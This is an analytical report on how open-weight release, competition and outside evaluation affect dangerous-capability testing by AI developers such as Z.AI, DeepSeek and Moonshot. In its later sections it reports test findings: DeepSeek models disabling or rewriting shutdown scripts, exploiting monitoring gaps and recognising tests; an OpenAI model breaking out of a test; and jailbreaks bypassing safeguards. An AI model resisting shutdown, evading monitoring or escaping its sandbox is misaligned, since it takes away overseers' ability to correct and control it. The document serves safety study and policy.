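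Tse and colleagues regard these intermediaries as the main place where identity checks and monitoring can still happen. But each intermediary sees only some of a model's use, and an outside host may have no duty to share its records with the developer, or may even have promised its customers not to. Restrictions on use also tend to disappear when people upload altered versions of a model.

The developer's own API gives a skewed picture of misuse, because people with something to hide have the most reason to run the weights privately. A low rate of misuse on the API could therefore mislead the developer about how often people misuse downloaded copies. The API is more useful for finding accidents and unexpected uses by people who aren't hiding anything. It also lets the developer see some attempted misuse and include it in tests of the next model.

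### Staged release

A staged release lets a developer gather some monitoring evidence before publishing the weights. It might first host the model for a few chosen users, then for the public, and publish the weights only if the evidence is reassuring. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four successively larger versions between February and November. But each version could be downloaded, so OpenAI had to look for misuse without seeing how people used the model.

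Thinking Machines proposes adding hosted fine-tuning as a stage between ordinary API access and open weights. Users could retrain the model while the weights stayed on the company's machines, so the company could monitor users and revoke their access. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using this stage to study realistic misuse typically wouldn't want to restrict what users train on. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

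Z.AI tried a short staged release with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 it announced that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected. GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, within two hours each, compared with 29 for its predecessor. Z.AI gave selected security partners access, worked on the model's safeguards, and published the weights on 28 August. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

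Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice, though some of them work for Z.AI. The model card gives hacking scores but no findings from the two weeks, so it is harder to tell what the company learned. Vetted partners can find flaws in a model, but they don't behave like criminals, so this stage was closer to extra testing than to monitoring.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) later found, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor. Downloaders could have removed the safeguards anyway, so the delay's main benefit was probably the head start it gave defenders. Anthropic had given trusted defenders early access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

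Two weeks is also short for a thorough outside assessment. CAISI finished assessing the previous model, GLM-5.2, 22 days after Z.AI released the weights. A longer stage would help, but attackers who know the weights are coming could still wait for them.

Staging costs less than an ordinary delay because the developer can charge for hosted access in the meantime, but the developer still risks losing users to competitors. On one coding benchmark in Z.AI's own comparison, GLM-5.3 scored 88.2 and Kimi K3 scored 88.3, so a programmer who wanted weights immediately had little reason to wait. Judging by the later download figures, a two-week delay seems to have done no lasting damage. A three-month stage might reveal more about misuse, but it would last about as long as Moonshot took to follow Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

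## Competition on openness and the comparison with models already released

A two-week delay seems to have done Z.AI little harm, but a developer deciding whether to run another test can't know how much a delay will hurt it, because that depends on what its rivals publish in the meantime. The developer can also use rivals' models as an excuse to skip the test, since a model that adds nothing to what people can already download may not seem worth testing.

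### What open-weight developers compete for

Published weights bring in no money directly, so developers release them for other benefits. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists several: wide adoption, products that other companies build around the model, the chance to set a technical standard, and harm to a competitor that charges for something similar. Outsiders suffer much of the harm from misuse, so a developer pursuing these benefits may release more than is good for society.

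Releasing an open-weight model early probably helps a developer attract users. Programmers retrain a popular model, compress it and write software for it, which makes it more attractive to the next user. A rival that releases a month later has to persuade people to redo some of that work. Testing uses up part of a developer's lead, along with staff time and computing power that could have gone into raising the scores that attract downloads. But people who download a model aren't tied to a subscription, so a later, better model can win them over.

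In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report is a political document that compares these models to Huawei's network equipment and calls for an American alternative, but it gives the clearest account of what business users want. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They found Chinese models in wide use across the American economy, and attributed this to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best American systems.

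Three companies are too few to represent all American business. Still, the committees did not list safety testing among the main reasons companies adopt the models, and if customers choose on price and performance, a developer gains little by spending an extra month on pathogen tests. The committees also found that much of the models' use is hard to track, because companies adapt and rename them. A developer that tested carefully would get little credit from people who don't know whose model they are using.

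Price competition is a weaker explanation for missing tests than competition on speed. Price competition could leave developers with less money for tests, because any company with the hardware can host a published model, so the developer can't charge much more than other hosts do. But according to the House Homeland Security Committee, leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. A company that can afford such losses to win users could also afford a $1.9 million laboratory trial.

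National standing matters as well. The committees say that China's State Council has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and they see open weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes a more divided policy. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for risk awareness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. Chinese developers therefore have political reasons both to publish strong models and to avoid an embarrassing disaster.

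Politics and commerce may discourage Chinese developers from publishing test results more than from running tests. In 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Experts told the outlet that Chinese firms keep such matters private to avoid damaging market confidence. Sarah Sun, who directs the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, said that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, publish risk reports partly to raise money. If so, competition for investors and customers can lead American firms to publish their findings and Chinese firms to withhold them.

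### How little time there is between releases

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro exactly 100 days after Kimi K3. The eight weeks of laboratory sessions in the trial by Hong and colleagues would have taken more than half of that time, not counting the time needed to recruit participants and analyse the results. New models come out more often across the field than from any one company. On 4 December 2026 alone, TechNode reported on an open model from Alibaba and a new flagship model from its Chinese competitor MiniMax.

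Commey compared how long five releases took to go from announcing a model to publishing its weights. OpenAI took 264 days for the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019. The weights for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day of the announcement, and Kimi K3's came out 11 days after. Commey picked the five to illustrate different ways of releasing a model, so they don't establish a trend. The interval is also a poor measure of testing, because a developer can finish testing before the announcement. OpenAI, for example, delayed gpt-oss for testing before its same-day release.

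Short intervals make slow tests impractical, but they aren't direct evidence that a developer dropped a test because of a rival. Some recent behaviour suggests that competing developers don't always cut safety work. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, and that Alibaba and Tencent have since announced similar measures for their own advanced models. These companies compete for the same users, so each has less to fear from the extra work once several of them accept it.

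### Whether closed developers face the same race

Competitive pressure supports the claim that openness weakens testing only if that pressure affects open developers more than closed ones. Closed developers also race to release models, and Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro may be one result. A closed developer may lose more money from a delay than an open one, because it earns fees as soon as it hosts a model.

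Suppose that the developer in the worked example has to wait for its test result before releasing, and that waiting reduces its earnings of 100. A closed developer that bears all the harm would release untested if waiting cost it more than about 47. An open developer that bears all the harm would accept any loss below 100, because it would rather withhold the weights than publish them untested. If each bore only 5% of the harm, the open developer would accept a loss of up to about 21, while the closed one wouldn't wait at all. Time pressure alone should therefore discourage testing before release more among closed developers than open ones.

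A closed developer that launches early can still act on tests it runs afterwards, so a race to release may only delay its tests while leading an open developer to skip them. This is probably the best argument that competition matters more under open release, but it depends as much on released weights being impossible to recall as on competition.

Closed developers also have more room to slow down when they lead the market. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that Anthropic moved the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to allow more time for safeguards. A company several months behind would find such a delay harder, whether its models were open or closed.

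Competition sometimes changes how a company releases its models before it changes how the company tests them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how the Chinese company Baidu abandoned a closed strategy and published the weights of some of its flagship models. Such a company keeps much of its staff and many of its habits, so comparing its tests before and after the change would give better evidence of how open release affects testing than comparing it with OpenAI.

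### "People can already download something similar"

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Measuring it is sensible because if ten downloadable models give an attacker the same help, withholding an eleventh prevents little harm and deprives honest users of its benefits. Commey credits Kapoor and colleagues with arguing that developers should judge an open model against its substitutes, and notes that NIST, the American standards agency, also asks for attention to marginal risk in its draft guidance.

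A test is worth less to a developer that releases after others if it counts only the harm its own model adds. In the worked example, a dangerous open model causes harm of 10,000, but it adds only 500 if similar models are already available. For a developer that bears all the harm it adds, this reduces the value of a perfect test from 95 to 20. A developer that bears only 5% of the added harm would bear 25 for releasing a dangerous model, and would release it whatever the test result. The test is therefore worth nothing to that developer, whereas it would be worth 20 if no similar models were available.

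But the developer has assumed that its model is no more dangerous than the others, which is one of the things a test would check. A careful developer has more reason to test when it is less sure of this assumption. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of being well ahead of its rivals and adding the full 10,000 in harm. The test is then worth 67.5 to a developer that bears all the added harm and 2 to one that bears 5% of it.

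The comparison takes more work than testing one model because the developer also has to test its rivals' models, with the same tools and the same retraining. For gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained only its own model, which erred on the side of caution. A developer that retrained only its rivals' models could make almost any release look harmless. If models behave differently when they detect a test, the results may be wrong for both the developer's model and its rivals'.

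General benchmarks can't replace tests of dangerous capabilities. Two models with similar overall scores can perform differently on questions about viruses. OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss beat its open-weight rivals on some biology tests but only matched them on others. Thinking Machines also had to run capability tests to compare Inkling with existing open-weight models.

Many people who can download a model can't run it. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. Suppose another company published a model that was no better at hacking but ran on a single chip. It would give that hacking ability to many people who couldn't have run Kimi K3, even though a comparison based only on capability would show no increase. A company that follows the leaders with smaller, cheaper models may therefore add considerable risk without ever having the most capable one.

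### Many small increments

Even accurate comparisons can let risk build up when developers repeat them, because each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose a beginner using the best downloadable model has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous task. Every developer publishes a model only if it raises that chance by no more than one percentage point over the best model then available for download.

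| Releases so far | Beginner's chance of success | Increase from latest release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | – | – |
| 1 | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 3 | 5% | 1 point | 3 points |
| 10 | 12% | 1 point | 10 points |

After ten releases, a beginner's chance of success has risen from 2% to 12%, even though every developer has obeyed the rule. If 100 beginners made an attempt each year, ten more would succeed. A fixed ceiling of 5% on that chance would have stopped the fourth release.

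Each developer could truthfully say that withholding its own model would have prevented only a small part of the increase in danger, and add that a rival would probably have published something similar a few weeks later. This reasoning makes sense for a single release but is dangerous if every developer follows it, because the small increases add up. Developers could avoid this problem by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, or by agreeing on a level of danger that no open model may exceed.

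Small increments are also very hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6% by the usual statistical standard, a trial would need about 8,100 people using each model. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 77 people using models. A developer could therefore run a large, expensive trial and find no significant difference between its model and its rivals' models, even if its own adds a full percentage point. Written tests can detect smaller differences cheaply, but someone must then judge what a few extra correct answers mean for a real attack.

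The value of restraint also depends on which danger one fears most. Someone mainly worried about humans losing control of far more capable AI might tolerate open releases that lead to deaths through misuse, if outside researchers could use the weights to make later systems safer. On this view, restraint matters most once models can greatly speed up AI research, spread and sustain themselves without help, or help to develop new biological weapons. The argument is weaker if researchers mostly need small models, because developers could publish those and keep the largest ones closed. Developers would also still need to test their models, because otherwise nobody would know when one had gained any of these abilities.

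### Who withholding a model delays

Commey analyzes marginal risk mathematically, based on whose access a release would change. Commey supposes that a developer already has a model that could help both attackers and defenders, and that a planner chooses how to release it for the good of society. The planner can keep the model hosted, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish at once with safeguards, or publish at once with few restrictions.

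Commey's model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency, can steal weights, build their own AI model or use a foreign one. Ordinary defenders can also find substitutes, but perhaps more slowly. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find a substitute at random times, independently of each other and at constant average rates, and that a group either has the capability or doesn't. Sophisticated attackers can strip the safeguards from published weights, but safeguards still deter some opportunistic attackers.

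If a group finds substitutes at rate λ, and future years count less at rate ρ, its discounted access while the model stays hosted is:

*A* = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A group's discounted access under withholding rises with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes. This leads to the main proposition, that withholding gives sophisticated attackers more discounted access than defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. With Commey's illustrative rates, attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. Their discounted access is about 2.09 and 1.90 years, respectively, out of a possible 2.86.

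With the same rates, a sophisticated attacker has about a 61% chance of already having a substitute after one year, so immediate release would raise the chance of access by 39 percentage points. It would add 50 points for defenders and nearly 100 for an opportunistic attacker with no other route to the capability. The claim that people can already download something similar may therefore be much closer to true for a spy agency than for an amateur.

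Commey does not conclude that developers should publish. Amateur misuse, lasting harm and defenders' ability to use the model can all reverse the ranking of release options. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing at once with safeguards came out best in 43.6%, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, hosted access in 18.3% and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%. These shares aren't probabilities, and the share for hosted access varied from 7.7% to 32.3% when Commey changed the ranges of the assumptions.

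A head start helps only if defenders finish deploying protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. For a two-week window like Z.AI's, Commey's formula and illustrative rates give about a 9% chance that a typical defender finishes in time. The rates are guesses, and defenders can protect some software in days, but the figure suggests that competition may keep such windows too short to do much good.

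Commey's model assumes the developer already knows what its AI model can do, so it doesn't analyse the decision to test. But each of the four policies is best under some assumptions, which shows how much a responsible decision depends on measurement. Commey says a release committee should at least collect the results of malicious fine-tuning, estimates of how soon each group could find a substitute, and the number of people who would gain the capability from release. It should also consider worst cases and how far safeguards hinder legitimate users. The most important rates in Commey's model remain unmeasured, so a developer that cites the main proposition to justify a release, without estimating those rates for its own AI model, is assuming what it needs to show.

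### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek's new policy makes comparison with rivals a formal part of the release decision. In a 12-page summary published on its website on 3 December 2026, the company says it remains committed to open weights and does not regard openness itself as a risk. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that, for each of these, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available for that kind of release reduce the risk enough.

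DeepSeek requires separate approvals for offering a model as a hosted service and for releasing its weights. It also compares each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models, then places it in one of three tiers. It does this separately for each danger, so a model with mediocre overall scores can still be placed in the top tier for hacking.

| Tier | The model's standing for that danger | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
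|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | The standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, mitigations, a test without guardrails, consideration of staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

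In the red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses how close the remaining risk comes to limits it considers unacceptable. The analysis draws on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which sets five red lines across the four dangers. 观察者网 explains that these take account of where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers mitigations that keep working after release, which favours measures such as filtering the training data over filters on a server. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

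DeepSeek's AI ethics committee approves the release of L2 and L3 weights. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. That separation protects the evaluation more than it protects the release decision, because the committee includes people whose teams benefit from a launch.

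DeepSeek also promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. In the card, the company must confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy, name the dangers covered, summarise the results (including any from outside evaluators) and give its reasons for release. According to 程, DeepSeek's internal risk estimates must record the severity and likelihood of each harm, the uncertainty, and the marginal and cumulative contribution of the release. Recording cumulative risk responds directly to the problem of small increments, though the policy as reported sets no limit on it.

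As written, the tiers strengthen testing in several ways. Even for L1, the easiest route, DeepSeek must measure a model against the best open model for each danger, a comparison whose result a follower might otherwise assume. Models that move ahead of other open models, whose release is most likely to add risk, face more scrutiny. A developer that keeps its promise about the model card would also give outsiders something to check, and they would know whether it had run any tests.

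The test without guardrails is less demanding than its name suggests. Press accounts describe removing the filters that run on DeepSeek's servers and testing the model as a downloader would first receive it. They don't mention training away its refusals, as Thinking Machines did, or making it better at dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did. A model that still refuses could look less capable than it is and be assigned too low a tier. The accounts also differ on when the test applies. 程 lists it among the conditions for L2, while 观察者网 and TechNode say every open-weight candidate must take it.

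The tier boundaries also rise as the models of DeepSeek's rivals improve. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek's candidate scores 60. The candidate is in L2 and needs a red-line analysis. If another developer then releases an open model that scores 65, DeepSeek's candidate drops to L1 and no longer needs the analysis, though it is as dangerous as before. The L3 boundary likewise rises as closed models improve.

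L1 releases can't raise the maximum capability of open models, because each one is weaker than a model already public. That maximum rises when a developer approves an L2 or L3 release, or when a competitor with no such policy publishes a stronger model. But if the strongest open model has already crossed a red line, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one under L1 without checking whether it had crossed the line too. Applying the red-line analysis to all three tiers would require that check.

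The policy may also encourage developers to let a rival release first. A company with an L2 model can submit to more tests and seek the committee's approval, or wait until a rival publishes something stronger. Waiting would mean fewer downloads, so it won't always be attractive. Evaluators could also reach L1 by testing their own model less thoroughly than the rival's. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. Outsiders would therefore struggle to notice strategic waiting or uneven testing.

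It isn't clear why DeepSeek wrote the policy. An outside evaluation it had commissioned from Concordia AI had appeared a week earlier, and Chinese competitors were already announcing safeguards. DeepSeek had also received unwelcome attention abroad. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attackers who breached several large South Korean financial institutions that autumn used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

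The policy's status is also uncertain. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek published the summary, 观察者网 noticed it was gone from the company's website and relied on copies that readers had saved. The outlet gave no reason for the removal. Until DeepSeek restores the document or publishes a model card with the promised statement, outsiders can't be sure that the company still intends to follow the policy.

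## Reputation, customers and testing by outsiders

Outsiders can download the weights of DeepSeek's open-weight models and test what they can do, without relying on the company's policy. A developer that expects this has a reason to look for dangerous capabilities before somebody else announces one. But it might also decide that others will do the testing for free.

### Why open weights are easier to test

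Anyone who tests a closed model depends on the company that hosts it. When AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets past the safeguards on many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly check the final version. Testers of an open-weight model can download the final version without asking anyone for access.

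Refusals also hinder outside testing. The safety nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish running a hacking benchmark on Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI avoided this problem by using versions of the closed American models with some safeguards switched off, but few outsiders can get those versions. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

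Downloaded weights also stay the same between tests, so a second team can check the first team's work. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face, ran it on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores to confirm that the set-up worked. Z.AI had placed the model's capability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private software test that CAISI had written, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

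Outsiders still need hardware to run an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* estimates that running GLM-5, a slightly earlier model than GLM-5.2, takes at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Outside testers also make less use of their access than they could. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, and Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model through an API even though the weights were public. Neither retrained the model it tested, as an attacker might, so a developer that left the testing to them would still not know the worst its model could do.

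### Testing first or leaving it to others

In the worked example, an open developer that bears 0.5% of the harm loses only 50 by releasing a dangerous model and earns 100, so it would release the model whatever a test showed, and the test is worth nothing to it. This can change if outsiders may discover the danger after release and the bad publicity would cost the developer another 200. If discovery is certain, releasing a dangerous model costs 250, so the developer would rather withhold it, and a test is worth 7.5. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the test is worth 2.5, and at 25% or below it is worth nothing.

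Strategic ignorance is also less attractive when outsiders are likely to discover a model's dangers. A developer that avoids a test can't expect the danger to stay hidden for long, although it can still tell a court that it didn't know about the danger when it published the weights.

A closed developer has more reason than an open one to leave testing to outsiders. Suppose a closed developer bears all the harm but can count on outsiders to find a danger early enough for it to prevent half the damage. Its own test is then worth 20 instead of 45. An open developer can't withdraw the weights, so a discovery after release prevents little harm, and its own test is still worth close to 95. But an open developer that bears almost none of the harm may be happy to wait for outsiders to test the model. It gets their results for free and can use them for its next model, and if they find nothing, that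 reassures customers just as the developer's own test would.

The chance of discovery depends on how well known the model is. At least six organisations tested GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. A smaller company that releases a cheaper model a few months later can expect much less attention.

Discovery by outsiders can also help the developer. Nine days after Z.AI released GLM-5.2, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found it level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws. Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for such work at close to frontier level. A security team would read that as an endorsement, though the same skill helps attackers. In the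 worked example, if discovery brought the developer 20 in new business instead of costing it 200, the developer would have even less reason to find the danger first.

### What Z.AI did after the tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. Across all its cyber tests combined, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models and also found it a few months behind, in both hacking and biology. AISI put the gap on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The three teams used different tests and got similar results, which is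 stronger evidence than a developer could provide by testing its own model.

SaferAI and CAISI reported different refusal results for GLM-5.2, probably because their requests were worded differently. SaferAI reported that the model refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology. CAISI found that the model refused most of a set of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't state one. For an open-weight model, the capability results matter more than the refusal results.

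CAISI recorded that Z.AI had published no results of its own on hacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2. The Next Web adds that the company published no safety framework for the model and did not answer questions from the news site TechCrunch. With GLM-5.3, by contrast, Z.AI delayed releasing the weights for two weeks. It also published scores on two hacking benchmarks, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. One was ExploitBench, which CAISI had used. Some Z.AI staff later wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI.

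The new scores filled a gap CAISI had pointed out, so the outside tests may well have contributed. But Z.AI attributed the delay to the model's fast-growing hacking ability, and high hacking scores also attract security companies as customers. If criticism had been the main cause, Z.AI would probably have put most of its effort into the safeguards, which both SaferAI and CAISI had found lacking. The clearest change was in what Z.AI published, since Fasano and colleagues still got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own models.

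Its delay also didn't bring the main government test forward. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out, and found it more capable at hacking than other open-weight models.

### What DeepSeek and Moonshot did

The first large American government test of DeepSeek's models had little visible effect. In September 2025, CAISI reported that the most secure of them, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. About two months later DeepSeek released V3.2, apparently without testing its safety first, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have tested in private, as the South China Morning Post's sources said it had done that year, but it did not publish any results.

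The report may have been easier to ignore because the tester, CAISI, is part of the American government. In the same evaluation, CAISI also accused DeepSeek's models of repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives, according to its parent agency, NIST (2025), and a Chinese company could dismiss that as politics. CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was milder and found the model's capabilities about eight months behind the frontier.

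By the autumn of 2026, the critics included Chinese organisations. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, but also found that the model could disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring (AsiaOne, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, 2026). The model disabled its shutdown script in 39% of tests when only warned of the shutdown and in about 2% when told to allow it (Blanco, *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests*, 2026). One sentence in the instructions largely prevented the behaviour, so the 39% figure is weak evidence of how the model would behave under a careful operator.

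A month later Concordia AI published a test of another model, V4 Pro 0813, which DeepSeek had commissioned and paid for. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says that DeepSeek had no say over the findings and that the fee did not depend on them. The assessment covered hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and tested it with and without the extra filters that a hosting company can add.

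V4 Pro 0813 rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without the filters, which is how a downloader would get it, and in 12% with them. Concordia AI saw frequent signs that the model recognised it was being tested, including in the shutdown tests, and advises caution about those results. The shutdown tests also measure how the model tends to behave rather than what it is able to do.

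Concordia AI found that the model could help people find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target alone. The model beat human scores on some biology benchmarks. In all five areas, its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The filters restored 18 to 47 of those points, with the largest gain in biology.

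These results came too late to affect the release. According to *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026), DeepSeek released the model on 13 August and Concordia AI published its results on 25 November. Concordia AI must have done at least the comparison with GLM-5.3 after the release, because Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 a day after DeepSeek released its model.

DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights appeared about a week after the Concordia AI report, according to ChinaTechNews. DeepSeek probably commissioned the test and drafted the policy as parts of one effort, rather than writing the policy in reaction to the 40% figure. A week is very little time to design three tiers of risk and an approval process, and the policy borrows from a framework that Concordia AI helped to write. The policy also would not have required much more for this model, since a model weaker than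 the best open one in every area falls into the lowest tier. The more interesting change is that DeepSeek paid for an outside test at all, a year after it had apparently published none of its own. Earlier criticism, pressure from the Chinese government or the example of competitors might explain that change.

Moonshot's case differs because CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 while it was still a hosted service, when a bad result could have prevented the release of its weights. They found it well behind the best closed models, and Moonshot published the weights on schedule. That result gave Moonshot no strong reason to do otherwise, so we can't tell from this case how it would have responded to an alarming result. Moonshot did reduce the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the government tests are only one of several possible reasons.

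### Business and public customers

Reputation affects a developer's earnings only if customers care about it. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* advises companies to evaluate GLM-5.2 themselves and says that safety claims are becoming an issue in purchasing. But this is advice to buyers, and their behaviour suggests that they do not give safety claims much weight.

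Seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall describes. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) called the two months to late August a breakout period for open models and singled out GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. By then, the hosting company Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The critical tests of GLM-5.2 came out that same summer. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST, although DeepSeek had published no tampering test for R1.

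This doesn't prove that customers are indifferent to missing tests, because the models were cheap and good and might have spread even faster with better documentation. A fair comparison would need two models of similar price and ability, only one of which came with published dangerous-capability tests. The closest example is OpenAI's gpt-oss and its Chinese rivals in the summer of 2025. People downloaded gpt-oss in large numbers, so thorough tests evidently don't drive users away, though OpenAI's brand probably contributed more to those downloads than the results of its biology tests.

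Some customers want models that refuse less, which is what safety testers complain about. When an OpenAI model broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face first turned to commercial American models to analyse the attack. They refused to examine some of the malicious code, so it used GLM-5.2. A developer could conclude from this that fewer refusals can win business, but not that testing loses business, because a developer can measure a model's hacking ability and still let it help defenders.

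Business customers are also more likely to ask about dangers to themselves than about dangers to other people. CAISI tested whether hidden instructions in emails, calendars and documents could hijack GLM-5.2 into working against its user. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded, and a company choosing an office assistant would value that result. It would have little commercial reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen. Customer pressure may therefore lead to more security testing but few additional dangerous-capability evaluations.

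Governments have broader interests than companies. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure in October 2026. *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) describes the trials as a way to learn the capabilities and limitations of different technologies, and also reports plans for a faster response to AI-related cyberattacks. A large public buyer could refuse any model that came without a dangerous-capability evaluation, which would give developers a direct financial reason to supply one. But if the agencies run the tests themselves, they take over work that the developer might have done.

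### Investors, rankings and promises

Investors have rewarded Z.AI for capability. Its market value was $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion on 17 July, after it had released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, so shareholders were betting heavily on future growth. Hugging Face reports that the shares rose by 34% on the day of GLM-5's release, and the lack of safety tests didn't prevent that rise. Investors might react very differently to a disaster, but a company whose value depends on its next strong model has an obvious reason to release it soon.

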